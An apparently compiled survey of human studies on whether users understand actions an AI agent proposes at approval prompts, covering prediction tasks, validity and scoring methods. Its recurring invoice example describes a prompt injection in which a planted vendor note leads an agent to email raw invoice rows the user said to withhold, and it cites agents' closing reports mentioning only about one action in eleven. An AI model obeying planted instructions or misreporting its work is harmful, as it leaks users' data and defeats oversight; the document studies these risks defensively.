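# Measuring whether users understand the actions an AI agent proposes: the design and validity of human studies

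## What is being measured when a user is said to understand an agent's action?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools. If a user asks for a team to be told that a meeting has moved, a chatbot can draft the message, while an agent can change the calendar entry and send the emails itself. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works with ordinary software that runs the tools. Because an agent's steps can delete files, spend money or disclose private information, many agents stop before some of them and ask a person for permission. The step awaiting permission is a proposed action, and the message that shows it and lets the user allow or refuse it is an approval prompt.

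Approval protects the user only if the user can tell what the action will do. In human studies, researchers test this by showing participants proposed actions, some of them harmful, and recording which ones the participants allow and what they believe will happen. "Understanding an action" can mean several things, so how much a study proves depends on what it recorded.

Approval prompts are short. In a typical one, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks to run a command on the user's computer. An example in Anthropic's documentation shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`), and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer yes, yes and don't ask again about commands of that form, yes and switch to an automatic mode, or no. ChatGPT shows a card with the app and the proposed action. The choices listed in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in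 ChatGPT* range from "Deny" through "Allow once" to "Always allow", though not every card offers all of them. Actions that may need review include sending an email, deleting a file, changing who can see a document, and making a purchase.

Even the test-suite prompt doesn't fully specify what the computer will do, because `npm test` runs whatever script the project's settings file lists under the name "test". An experienced programmer knows this and can check the file, but a newer one may accept the description without checking.

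Users can also arrange to see fewer prompts. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, reviews actions in the user's place. Michael and Roesner reserve the term "user-in-the-loop" for the opposite arrangement, in which the person judges whether an action breaks the rules and no software has detected a violation beforehand. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor's 2008 analysis of the people on whom secure systems rely, separates warnings, which alert users to a hazard they should avoid at once, from notices, which describe something and leave the judgement to the reader. An approval prompt halts the work as a forceful warning does, but its content is closer to a notice, because it appears before harmless emails as well as harmful ones and the user has to tell them apart.

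### The invoice example

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a study of approval interfaces, describes a case in which an agent's action is hard to understand. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the external auditor "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model takes in the user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The agent follows the planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor.

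The user reviews the request, and everything on the prompt is in order. The agent is allowed to use email, the auditor is the recipient the user named, and report.csv is an ordinary name for a file of totals. Yet the email would still send the auditor the data that the user told the agent to withhold.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, meaning one that a person can recognise only by relating the proposed action to earlier steps. A local violation is visible in the request itself, such as a proposal to email someone the user had ruled out. Printing the recipient's address in large type helps users notice the local kind but doesn't help with report.csv. To judge the invoice email, the user needs to know what the original instruction allowed, what is about to happen, and how the earlier steps connect the two. A conventional prompt shows only part of what is about to happen,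 so a user can read it carefully, understand all of it, and still have no way of knowing that the action is harmful. If that user clicks "Allow" in a study, the prompt is at least partly at fault.

The example also separates what the agent is allowed to do from what the user meant it to do, a distinction that Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) urge designers to make in *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of how software practitioners handle these requests. The agent is allowed to email the auditor, but the user meant the email to contain totals.

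A user understands a proposed action if they can correctly say what it would change, for whom, and whether that fits what they asked for. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor invoice totals only, and the agent proposes emailing a report that contains the individual invoice rows. A full answer would be "The auditor would get the individual invoice rows, and I said totals only." The answer "It emails the report to the auditor" is true but omits the conflict with the user's request. A researcher who accepts it as correct is measuring only whether the user can repeat the approval prompt.

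### Noticing, knowing, foreseeing and deciding

Four things may happen between the appearance of a prompt and the user's click: the user notices the prompt, knows what the action does, foresees its consequences, and decides. The first three correspond to the levels of situation awareness in Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of how people keep track of changing systems, such as an aircraft in flight. These levels are perceiving the relevant elements, comprehending what they mean for the person's goals, and projecting what will happen next. Endsley treated decisions separately because an operator can choose badly despite being well informed, or choose well by luck despite being badly informed. Hossain and colleagues drew on the same theory when they designed their interface.

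Cranor divides noticing a message into switching attention to it and maintaining attention long enough to take it in. A user in the middle of other work may see the familiar box, recognise it as an obstacle to finishing their task, and click before reading the file name. That user has noticed a prompt, but it is doubtful that they noticed this particular one. If a researcher later asks "Did the agent request permission?", the user will still truthfully answer yes.

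To know what the invoice email does, the user has to connect the file with its contents and the contents with the instruction. Authors define "comprehension" of such an action differently. Cranor uses the word to mean understanding the message's vocabulary, symbols and sentence. Endsley's second level also requires understanding what the situation means for the person's goals. A user who reads "send report.csv to the auditor" and could explain it to a colleague has comprehended the message in Cranor's sense. The same user falls short of Endsley's second level, because their goal was to keep the raw rows private and the sentence doesn't mention them.

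Foreseeing concerns what will be true after the click. The auditor will have a copy of every row and may store or forward it, and the user cannot count on getting it back. A user can know that the file contains raw rows without foreseeing these consequences, and may see the extra detail only as untidy. Another may know that emails are hard to recall but not know what this one contains. The gap between the two kinds of knowledge can be even wider for a command that deletes files, because the user may see exactly which folder will be deleted without realising that another program depends on it.

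Cranor warns against reading the framework as a strictly linear process, since people skip and repeat steps. For example, wondering whether the email could be recalled may lead a user to go back and open the file.

The user's decision about the action depends on more than understanding. Cranor points out that people who understand a security message may still not act on it because they doubt that it is accurate, expect the safe course to take too long, or care more about finishing the job. They may also be unsure what their answer will do. In Claude Code, a plain "No" in the main conversation stops the agent's current turn, whereas a "No" with a comment gives the agent a reason and lets it continue working. A user who has spotted the raw rows may still allow the email because they think refusing would throw away an hour of reconciliation.

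### What the click leaves open

Suppose a researcher prepares two versions of the invoice task. In one, report.csv holds only totals, and the email is harmless. In the other, the file holds the raw rows. Both versions use the same prompt, and participants can open the file. Four imaginary users might respond as follows.

| What the user does | File of totals | File of raw rows | Knows what the file holds? |
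|---|---|---|---|
| Approves without reading | Allows (correct) | Allows (incorrect) | No |
| Refuses every email with an attachment | Refuses (incorrect) | Refuses (correct) | No |
| Opens the file and compares it with the instruction | Allows (correct) | Refuses (correct) | Yes |
| Opens the file and decides that the auditor may as well have the rows | Allows (correct) | Allows (incorrect) | Yes |

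Showing users both harmful and harmless versions of an action helps a good deal in identifying who checked it. If every version is harmful, a user who refuses everything scores as well as one who checks, and if every version is harmless, so does a user who approves everything without reading. Hossain and colleagues measure both the share of harmful requests that people approve and the share of harmless ones, because an interface can reduce the first simply by making people reject everything.

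Yet the first and last users still give identical answers, although one knows exactly what the email contains and the other has no idea. More prompts of the same kind would not distinguish them. The researcher has to find out what each user thinks the email would do and score that separately from the click. Hossain and colleagues did record comprehension as a separate measure.

It is also debatable whether the last user made a mistake. The person who wrote "summary totals only" can change their mind, and if they approve the email knowing exactly what it contains, the prompt has worked. A study participant playing an employee bound by someone else's instruction is not free to change it. In the table, "incorrect" means only that the choice departs from the written instruction. To treat the choice as a failure of judgement, a researcher needs a further reason, such as a rule that the participant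 knew they had no authority to waive.

Refusals are no easier to interpret than approvals. Claude Code lets users attach a comment when they refuse, so a user might turn down the invoice email with the note "send it as a PDF". The raw rows stay where they are for the moment, and the study counts this as a harmful action stopped, even though the user missed the problem and will probably approve the PDF. Users can also make what Cranor, borrowing from the psychologist James Reason, calls slips, in which a person forms the right plan but presses the wrong button. Someone who understood everything and meant to refuse could then be counted among those who allowed the email.

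### Three kinds of validity

Whether a study's result deserves belief is a question of its validity, and three kinds matter for approval prompts.

Internal validity concerns cause and effect within the study. According to *How to Assess the External Validity and Model Validity of Therapeutic Trials*, a causal conclusion is sound if the cause came before the effect, the two vary together, and no other plausible explanation remains. If people who saw a redesigned prompt refused the raw-rows email more often than people who saw the old one, the difference can be attributed to the redesign only if the groups did not also differ in some other relevant way, such as experience with invoices.

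Construct validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what its designers meant it to measure. A study that counts refusals of harmful actions and reports the total as "understanding" lacks it, because a user who refuses every action would get a perfect score. *Mapping validity and validation in modelling for interdisciplinary research* found that some textbooks call this property "internal validity", so a claim that a study is internally valid may refer to its questionnaire and not its experimental design.

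Ecological validity is how far behaviour in a study matches behaviour in the setting that the study stands for. Researchers have applied the term to stimuli, tasks, settings, results and even theories, often without defining it, as *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* complains. *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings*, a work on sound perception, offers a more usable version that requires participants who represent the people of interest, conditions that represent the real ones, and a task that calls up similar thinking. A study can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a researcher might recruit working accountants and give them realistic invoices, but then tell them that some of the agent's requests are harmful. The task would then call up different thinking, because at their own desks the accountants would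 read the prompt in order to finish the reconciliation.

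## How can a study test whether people predict what an action will do?

In a prediction task, participants see a proposed action before it runs and say what it will change. The researcher then scores each answer against what the action actually changes. Two users who both click "Allow" may make quite different predictions.

For the invoice email, the task could run like this:

1. The researcher fixes the starting state: a mailbox, a folder of invoices, the instruction "summary totals only", and a report.csv that holds the individual invoice rows.
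2. The participant sees the approval prompt as a user would, and can open any file that a user could open.
3. The participant makes a prediction and can't change it afterwards.
4. The researcher runs the action in a copy of the system, where the auditor's address leads to a test inbox.
5. The researcher compares the copy before and after the action and scores the prediction against the difference.

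Researchers can determine the correct answer more reliably by running the action than by reading the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and the files they handle, and attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. One such command, `python3 setup.py`, runs whatever its script contains, as `npm test` does, so a researcher can misjudge its effect as easily as a participant can. Programmers already have tools for trying commands safely. For example, *ShellVis* (2026) describes a prototype that runs shell scripts (files of typed commands) in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and gives programmers feedback as they write.

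A copy will show that the rows arrived in the test inbox, but not whether a real auditor would have forwarded them, so the questions should cover only what the auditor receives. Comparing the copy before and after the action also doesn't show where the contents of report.csv came from. For that, the researcher needs a record of which files each new file was built from, like the one Hossain and colleagues keep in the software behind their approval interface.

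### Earlier forms of the task

Researchers gave phone users a similar test long before AI agents began asking for approval. In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions, such as "Read calendar events", on the page where the user installed it. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues asked 302 Android users three questions each, drawn at random from a set of eleven, about what a permission would let an app do. Respondents could tick one or more of four descriptions, or choose "none of these" or "I don't know".

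An answer counted as correct only if it included every true description and no false one. By that standard, 21% of the answers were correct, and eight people (2.6%) got all three questions right. Another 32% of answers contained something true but were incomplete or included something false. The strict marking matters a lot. For example, one question was about a permission to read text messages, which covers both sent and received ones. More than half of the respondents ticked sent messages and nearly half ticked received messages, but none of the 54 people who saw the question answered it correctly.

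The wrong answers also hinted at why people misunderstood a permission. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". Thirty people correctly ticked "Place phone calls", and 27 ticked "Charge purchases to your credit card", which suggests that many relied on the heading.

An Android permission covers anything the app might do with it from then on, so Felt and colleagues had no single event to compare the answers with. They relied instead on what they knew about Android. An agent's proposed action is a single event, so a researcher can run it and see what happens.

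Separate research on explainable AI tests whether people can predict a model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described two such tests in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts what the model will output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change for the model to give a different one.

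Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, but changed the counterfactual test. They edited the inputs themselves and asked participants to predict the model's new output, because this was easier to do at scale than asking people to invent edits. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In 39 test sessions, students with some training in computing or statistics made 2,166 predictions, first without explanations and then with them on the same items.

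Before seeing any explanations, participants were right 69.7% of the time in the forward test and 63.1% in the counterfactual test. Only two of the five types of explanation made a clear difference. LIME, which lists the features that weighed most in the model's decision, raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the income data. A method that shows a similar known case raised it by about 10 points in the counterfactual test. Both estimates have wide margins of error, roughly 9 points either way.

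Hase and Bansal's controls are probably more useful to a study of agents than these results. Hase and Bansal balanced the items so that the model was wrong on half of them. Otherwise, a participant could score well by ignoring the model and giving the true answer. Half of their edits left the model's output unchanged. An invoice study needs the same balance, or participants will learn to answer "raw rows" without opening anything.

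In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) told participants to predict the model's answer to a yes/no question, not to give their own. They found that the model's explanations made people's predictions more accurate. But human studies are hard to scale, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes, and researchers now often use language models in place of human participants.

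When language models stand in for human participants, results can vary with the model used. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from a specially trained model helped weaker language models predict that model's behaviour but made stronger ones worse at it. Studies of approval prompts need human participants anyway, because their purpose is to measure what people understand.

### Four ways to ask about the invoice email

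A multiple-choice item is the quickest to answer and to mark:

> If you allow this action, what will the auditor receive?
>
> A. The invoice totals and nothing else
> B. The individual invoice rows
> C. A link that the auditor needs your permission to open
> D. Nothing, until you send the draft yourself

The correct answer is B. Each of the other options should match a mistake that people plausibly make. Option A is what a user would expect from their own instruction, and someone who picks D has misunderstood what "Allow" does. Researchers should use a second item to ask whether the outcome fits the user's request, because a participant can choose B without noticing that the two conflict.

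The drawback is that option B mentions the problem. A participant who had never wondered what was in the file may now open it. A free-text item gives less away:

> In your own words, what will change if you allow this action, and for whom? Does that fit what you asked for?

A marker then needs a rubric, a written rule for awarding points. A participant could earn one point for saying that the auditor gets a copy of the file, one for saying that the file contains individual rows, and one for noticing that this breaks the instruction. The answer "It emails the report to the auditor" would earn one point out of three.

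The rubric should also record false claims, such as "the suppliers get a copy too". In a follow-up laboratory study, Felt and colleagues asked 25 people to explain the permissions of an app on their own phone, and marked overly broad answers separately from incomplete ones. This distinction is worth keeping for agents because people who overestimate what actions do may refuse harmless ones, while people who underestimate them may let harmful ones through.

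The researcher can also ask for a full list:

> List everything that will be different after this action, in any file, folder or inbox.

Suppose the comparison of before and after shows four changes, and a participant lists three, two of which are real. The participant has found 50% of the real changes, and 67% of their list is correct. Both figures are needed, because a participant could find every change by listing everything imaginable. This format is good at revealing side effects that the researcher didn't think to ask about. But it gives trivial changes, such as the new copy in the "Sent" folder, the same weight as the disclosure of the rows, unless the researcher decides beforehand which changes matter.

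A counterfactual item tests whether the participant knows what the outcome depends on:

> If report.csv held only totals, what would differ after the same action?

A good answer is that the auditor would get the totals without the rows, and the email would then fit the instruction. Someone who answers "Nothing, the auditor gets the report either way" is probably relying on the file name. This counterfactual question should come last because participants could infer from it that the file holds more than totals. A sensible order for the others is free text, then the list, then multiple choice, and participants should not be able to go back.

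### From answers to scores

Some correct answers to multiple-choice questions are lucky guesses. Suppose that a share k of participants know the answer and the rest choose at random among m options. The proportion of correct answers will then be p = k + (1 − k)/m. Rearranging this gives the usual correction for guessing:

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

If 70% of participants answer a four-option question correctly, the figure corrected for guessing is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%. On a two-option question, the same 70% corrects to 40%. A result below chance becomes negative, so 10% correct on a four-option question gives −20%. A negative figure usually means that participants share a misconception, since people who knew nothing would have done better by guessing.

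The formula assumes that people either know the answer or have no idea. A participant who can rule out options C and D and then guesses will be right half the time, and the formula turns that into 33%. If the question includes an "I don't know" option, some people who would have guessed choose it instead, and the formula then subtracts too much. In the Android quiz, between 16% and 33% of respondents chose "I don't know", depending on the question.

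Questions that let people tick several boxes have a much lower chance level. Four boxes allow 16 combinations, so Felt and colleagues compared their results with a chance level of 1/16, or about 6%. Their 21% is a poor score but well above random ticking.

A single choice doesn't show how sure the participant was. The researcher can ask for a probability instead: "How likely is it that the auditor will receive individual invoice rows?" The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the auditor receives the rows, a participant who said 90% scores 0.01, one who said 50% scores 0.25, and one who said 20% scores 0.64. The researcher averages these scores over all the questions, and a lower average is better.

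Lower Brier scores are better, and people get the best expected score by reporting their actual confidence. Someone who is 70% sure can expect a score of 0.21 if they say so and 0.30 if they claim certainty. But a low score doesn't prove that a person has read anything. If 80% of the statements in a study are true, a participant who answers "80%" every time will average 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for always answering "50%". The researcher should either use equal numbers of true and false statements or report what this strategy would have scored. Hossain and colleagues used the Brier score for a related purpose, to check participants' confidence ratings.

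Free-text answers need at least two markers, who work separately and don't know which prompt each participant saw. Researchers often report the percentage of cases in which the markers agree. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of people who write software with coding agents, two authors sorted 50 of the participants' requests by strategy and agreed on 90% of them.

Whether 90% agreement is impressive depends on how often the markers would agree by chance. If two markers each passed 90% of answers at random, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the same way as the correction for guessing, giving (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each marker passes half of the answers, chance agreement falls to 50%, and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80. Low agreement often means the rubric is vague, for example about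 whether "the invoice data" counts as "individual rows".

### When the outcome depends on something hidden

Suppose the auditor's address is a mailing list that forwards every message to eight people, and nothing on the prompt shows this. A participant who predicts that one person will receive the file is wrong, even though they reasoned well from what they could see.

Felt and colleagues had this problem with a question about Android's camera permission, which controls taking new photos and videos. Two of the four descriptions were about taking them, and the other two were about viewing and deleting photos taken by other apps. The researchers later found that any app could view or edit the photo library without permission, so the correct answer became all four. Only 7 of the 72 people who saw the question ticked them all. A respondent who ticked only the two descriptions about taking pictures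 understood what the permission controls but didn't know that apps could access the photo library without it.

One solution is to leave such items unscored. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) does this for predictions of a model's answers. Its human markers judge whether the explanation they have seen implies a particular answer to the new question. If it doesn't, the question is "unsimulatable" and doesn't count. This is fair to the participants, but it would be a mistake when evaluating an approval prompt, because it would exclude the cases in which the prompt leaves out something important. The raw rows in report.csv might be one such case.

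The choice of answer key depends on the study's purpose. To compare prompts, the researcher should score predictions against what happened in the copy, because that is what would happen to a user. To compare people, for example before and after training, it is fairer to score their predictions against what they could have learned from the prompt and the files they could open. A study can report both scores, and the gap between them gives a rough measure of how much the prompt leaves out.

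Participants should also be able to answer "It depends on something I can't see" and to say what it depends on. In the mailing list example, "It depends on who reads that address" is a better answer than a confident "one person", and a user who thinks of this may check who reads it.

### Predicting what an agent will choose

In the explainable-AI tests, people predict what a model will decide. At an approval prompt, the agent has already chosen an action, and the user has to predict its effects. People may be good at one of these and bad at the other. For example, an accountant might not expect an agent to email raw invoice rows, yet see immediately what would happen if it did.

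In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested how well people predict an AI model's choices. They asked 300 people in the United States to make decisions about money, such as how much of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. The participants then predicted the average choice of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, when it decided on a user's behalf. They earned a ten-cent bonus for each prediction within 10% of the model's average.

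Participants gave away 27 tokens on average and predicted that the model would give 32, but it gave 49. In all nine problems that participants had also faced, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the model's. Individuals also tended to predict choices similar to their own, so more generous people expected the model to be more generous. People who used AI more often were no more accurate.

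*Neural Transparency* (2025) also tests predictions of behaviour. Its 80 participants wrote instructions for an AI companion and predicted how strongly it would show each of eight traits.

Predictions of this sort matter when a user clicks "Always allow", because the user is then accepting choices that the agent hasn't made yet. They are weak evidence of whether someone understands the email on the screen, so a study that mixes the two kinds of question will produce a score that is hard to interpret.

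### Studies of AI agents so far

There appears to be no published study in which users predict what an agent's proposed action will change and researchers score the predictions against the result. Hossain and colleagues come closest, since they scored comprehension of actions awaiting approval, but their paper doesn't give the questions they asked.

Other studies test understanding after the agent has acted. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about finished agent runs, including what the agent had produced and which commands it had used. They were right 93% of the time with a new interface and 80% with an existing one. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) compared an agent whose steps users could follow and correct with one that changed the spreadsheet directly and then summarised what it had done. The study had 16 participants and was partly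 meant to test whether the first design improved their understanding of the agent's actions.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants marked each action the agent had carried out as "Fine with it," "Not what I wanted," or "Not sure." These answers are valuable evidence about what people want. They don't show whether people can predict what an action will do, as they must at an approval prompt, because someone can recognise an unwanted result that they didn't foresee.

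*Foresee* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did study foresight, though its participants carried out the actions themselves. The interface shows people the consequences of a step before they take it. In one example, an artist adds a sun to a digital painting. The picture looks the same whether the sun is on the background or on a separate layer, but if it is on the background, moving it later means repainting the sky. In a test with 24 people, some could match the picture they saw to the expected result without understanding what the step made possible later. An agent study would miss this if it measured only whether participants can predict the immediate result. For the invoice email, participants should also predict whether the user could get the rows back.

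### Quizzes make people pay attention

The main objection to prediction tasks is that they make people study a prompt they would normally skim. A user who wants to finish the reconciliation has no particular reason to work out everything an email will change unless, like a study participant, they have to answer questions about it.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed that the choice of task can change a study's conclusions. The study used a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a certain level. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision, a proxy task that stands in for the work the AI is supposed to help with. In the other, 102 people judged the food themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation. The explanations either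 showed four similar plates or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

In the prediction experiment, accuracy was 64% with both types of explanation. When people judged the food themselves and the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with the similar plates and 48% with the ingredient lists. In the prediction experiment, 62% of participants preferred the AI with the similar plates, but 63% of those who judged the food themselves preferred the one with the ingredient lists. A designer who had run only the prediction task would have missed the difference in accuracy and might have misjudged which version people would like. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

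They suspect that attention is the reason. Participants had to think about the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but not to judge a plate of food. When another 11 people judged the food while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction experiment. Talking may have made them think harder. If so, free-text questions could distort behaviour more than multiple choice does, because they also make people put their reasoning into words.

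The evidence is indirect because participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study predicted an AI's decision, not the effects of an action. Still, the objection is serious, because an approval prompt seems at least as easy to skim as a plate of food.

A quiz measures the most people can understand rather than what they usually understand, so failures are more informative than successes. If participants study the invoice prompt with questions to guide them and still expect the auditor to receive only totals, users in a hurry are unlikely to do better. Felt and colleagues' laboratory participants could correctly explain, on average, only 39% of the permissions they described, even though they knew the app. The researchers had also asked them to read each permission aloud, which makes skimming an unlikely explanation. If participants do well, the prompt has enough information for someone who reads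 it carefully, but the researcher still doesn't know how many users do.

The ceiling is only approximate, because a bored volunteer may put less effort into imaginary invoices than an accountant would into real ones. It also applies to each prompt separately, so the prompt with the best quiz scores could do worse than another in everyday use if it takes longer to read. To measure both ability and habit, a researcher can first let participants click "Allow" or refuse, then remove the prompt and ask what they expected to happen, and finally show the prompt again and ask for a new prediction. Someone who gets the invoice email wrong from memory but right on the second look could have understood it but probably didn't read it closely. Someone who gets it wrong both times needed a better prompt or more knowledge. Because the questions will make participants more careful with later prompts, only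 the first click is unaffected by them.

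## Can confidence or self-reported understanding replace a test?

Asking people "Did you understand what this action would do?" or "How confident are you?" takes much less work than preparing and marking a prediction task, and neither question hints at what the file contains. But these questions can replace the task only if people who say they understood usually did.

Salerno and colleagues asked 115 software practitioners how well they understood their agents' behaviour. Of these, 73.0% reported full understanding and only 0.9% reported none. Yet almost half of the 18 practitioners they had interviewed earlier described partial understanding or none. The two groups were different people, and an interview gives someone time to discover what they can't explain. Without a test, we can't know which result is more accurate.

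Self-ratings sometimes track performance. The 54 students in *(Im)Paired Programming* built a small web game with AI help, rated how well they understood their code, and answered questions about it. Students who gave higher ratings tended to score higher, and the ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. Part of this correlation may come from combining two groups. Some students used an agent that wrote the code, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The chatbot users felt they understood more and also scored higher. The students had also spent up to 50 minutes on the code, so they had a much better basis for judging their understanding than a user glancing at an approval prompt.

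People who say they did *not* understand are probably worth believing. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), participants who reported poor understanding of a privacy policy got 44% on their first attempt at a quiz, below the average for people who saw the same versions.

Claims of confidence are harder to trust. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers whether AI-written assertions correctly described what a piece of code did. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition doesn't hold. The programmers were right on 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and the second figure is no better than chance. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions, and it was about the same whether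 their answers were right or wrong.

Some assertions came with a plain-English comment. Participants were less accurate when the comment left out one of the conditions than when it was exact, and more confident than when there was no comment (4.25 against 3.99). The description on an approval prompt can be incomplete in the same way, as in the invoice example. Before they had seen anything to judge, about three-quarters of the 303 participants in *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of deception through agents, felt sure they could spot problems with AI.

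### Faster checking and more confident mistakes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with agents.

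In the opening study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. Many participants found the agent's trace, the running record of its actions, long and repetitive.

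The researchers then tried three shorter summaries of the trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to the evidence, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants judged whether finished answers were right, and they identified wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each design had its own tasks, so some of the difference may come from task difficulty. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable.

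For the final study, the team built the specification into the trace and compared the new interface with the existing one. Twelve new participants each judged four answers, half of them wrong, with each interface and rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the existing interface and 37 of 48 with the new one. Correctly identifying a wrong answer took them an average of 271 seconds with the existing interface and 230 with the new one.

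The researchers reported these differences as Hedges' g, which puts seconds, percentages and rating points on a common scale. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual results spread), with a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. Here the time fell by 41 seconds and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds, which gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effect on accuracy was 0.18. Confidence in judgements that missed an error rose, with an effect of 0.85.

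The average confidence ratings show what went wrong. The number of judgements, in brackets, follows from the published accuracy figures.

| What participants did | Confidence, existing interface | Confidence, new interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 (22) | 4.71 (24) |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 (11) | 4.82 (11) |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 (13) | 4.23 (13) |
| Rejected a right answer | 1.50 (2) | none |

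With the existing interface, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a right one, so a low rating was a reason to look again. That difference disappeared with the new interface. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, but average confidence across all judgements rose from 4.17 with the existing one to 4.60 with the new one. A designer who had measured only confidence would have concluded that the new interface helped people judge the agent's work.

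With only twelve participants, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.52 to 0.94 for accuracy, so the new interface could have made people moderately worse at judging answers or much better. The interval for the time taken to find errors also includes zero. The interval for confidence in missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88, but it is probably too narrow because the calculation appears to treat 22 judgements as if they came from 22 different people. The missed errors may also have involved different people and tasks in each interface.

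In a study where 12 people use both interfaces, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect size is about 0.9 or larger. These results are good evidence that changing an interface can affect confidence and accuracy differently, but they don't establish how often this happens or how large the difference is.

### Defects that passed the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, a mistake the checks didn't catch. The programmers were told in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

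In one task, the agent had to total each member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A programmer could expose the mistake by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal it.

Of the 71 silent defects with usable results, participants fixed 28 and missed 43. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. Confidence didn't follow task difficulty either. Average confidence was 4.08 on the task with the hardest defect, which only one of 12 people fixed, and 3.83 on another task where half of the participants fixed the defect.

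Participants had some reason to feel confident, because in 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the compulsory checks. But they often reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. Similarly, someone who opens report.csv, sees tidy columns and clicks "Allow" may feel sure about the file without having checked whether it contains "summary totals only".

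People who rely on the agent's own summary have even less information. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed thousands of real coding sessions and found that agents' closing reports mentioned about one action in eleven.

Time spent on a task was a better guide than confidence to whether participants had fixed the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent checking.

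Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. People who generally gave high ratings didn't necessarily check more than people who gave low ones, so comparing ratings between people was not useful. Comparing one person's ratings across tasks was more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they had fixed it. Finding a mistake may itself make people feel thorough, so the rating could partly be a result of success. Still, participants also rated themselves higher on tasks where they had run the code more often than usual.

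The sensors added little. Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, and people who fixed a defect seemed to move their eyes less. But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed one, these differences disappeared or, for one measure, reversed. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't reliably distinguish fixed defects from missed ones.

Self-rated programming skill predicted performance better. Participants who called themselves beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How much people had used AI agents made no clear difference.

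### Confidence barely moved when performance changed

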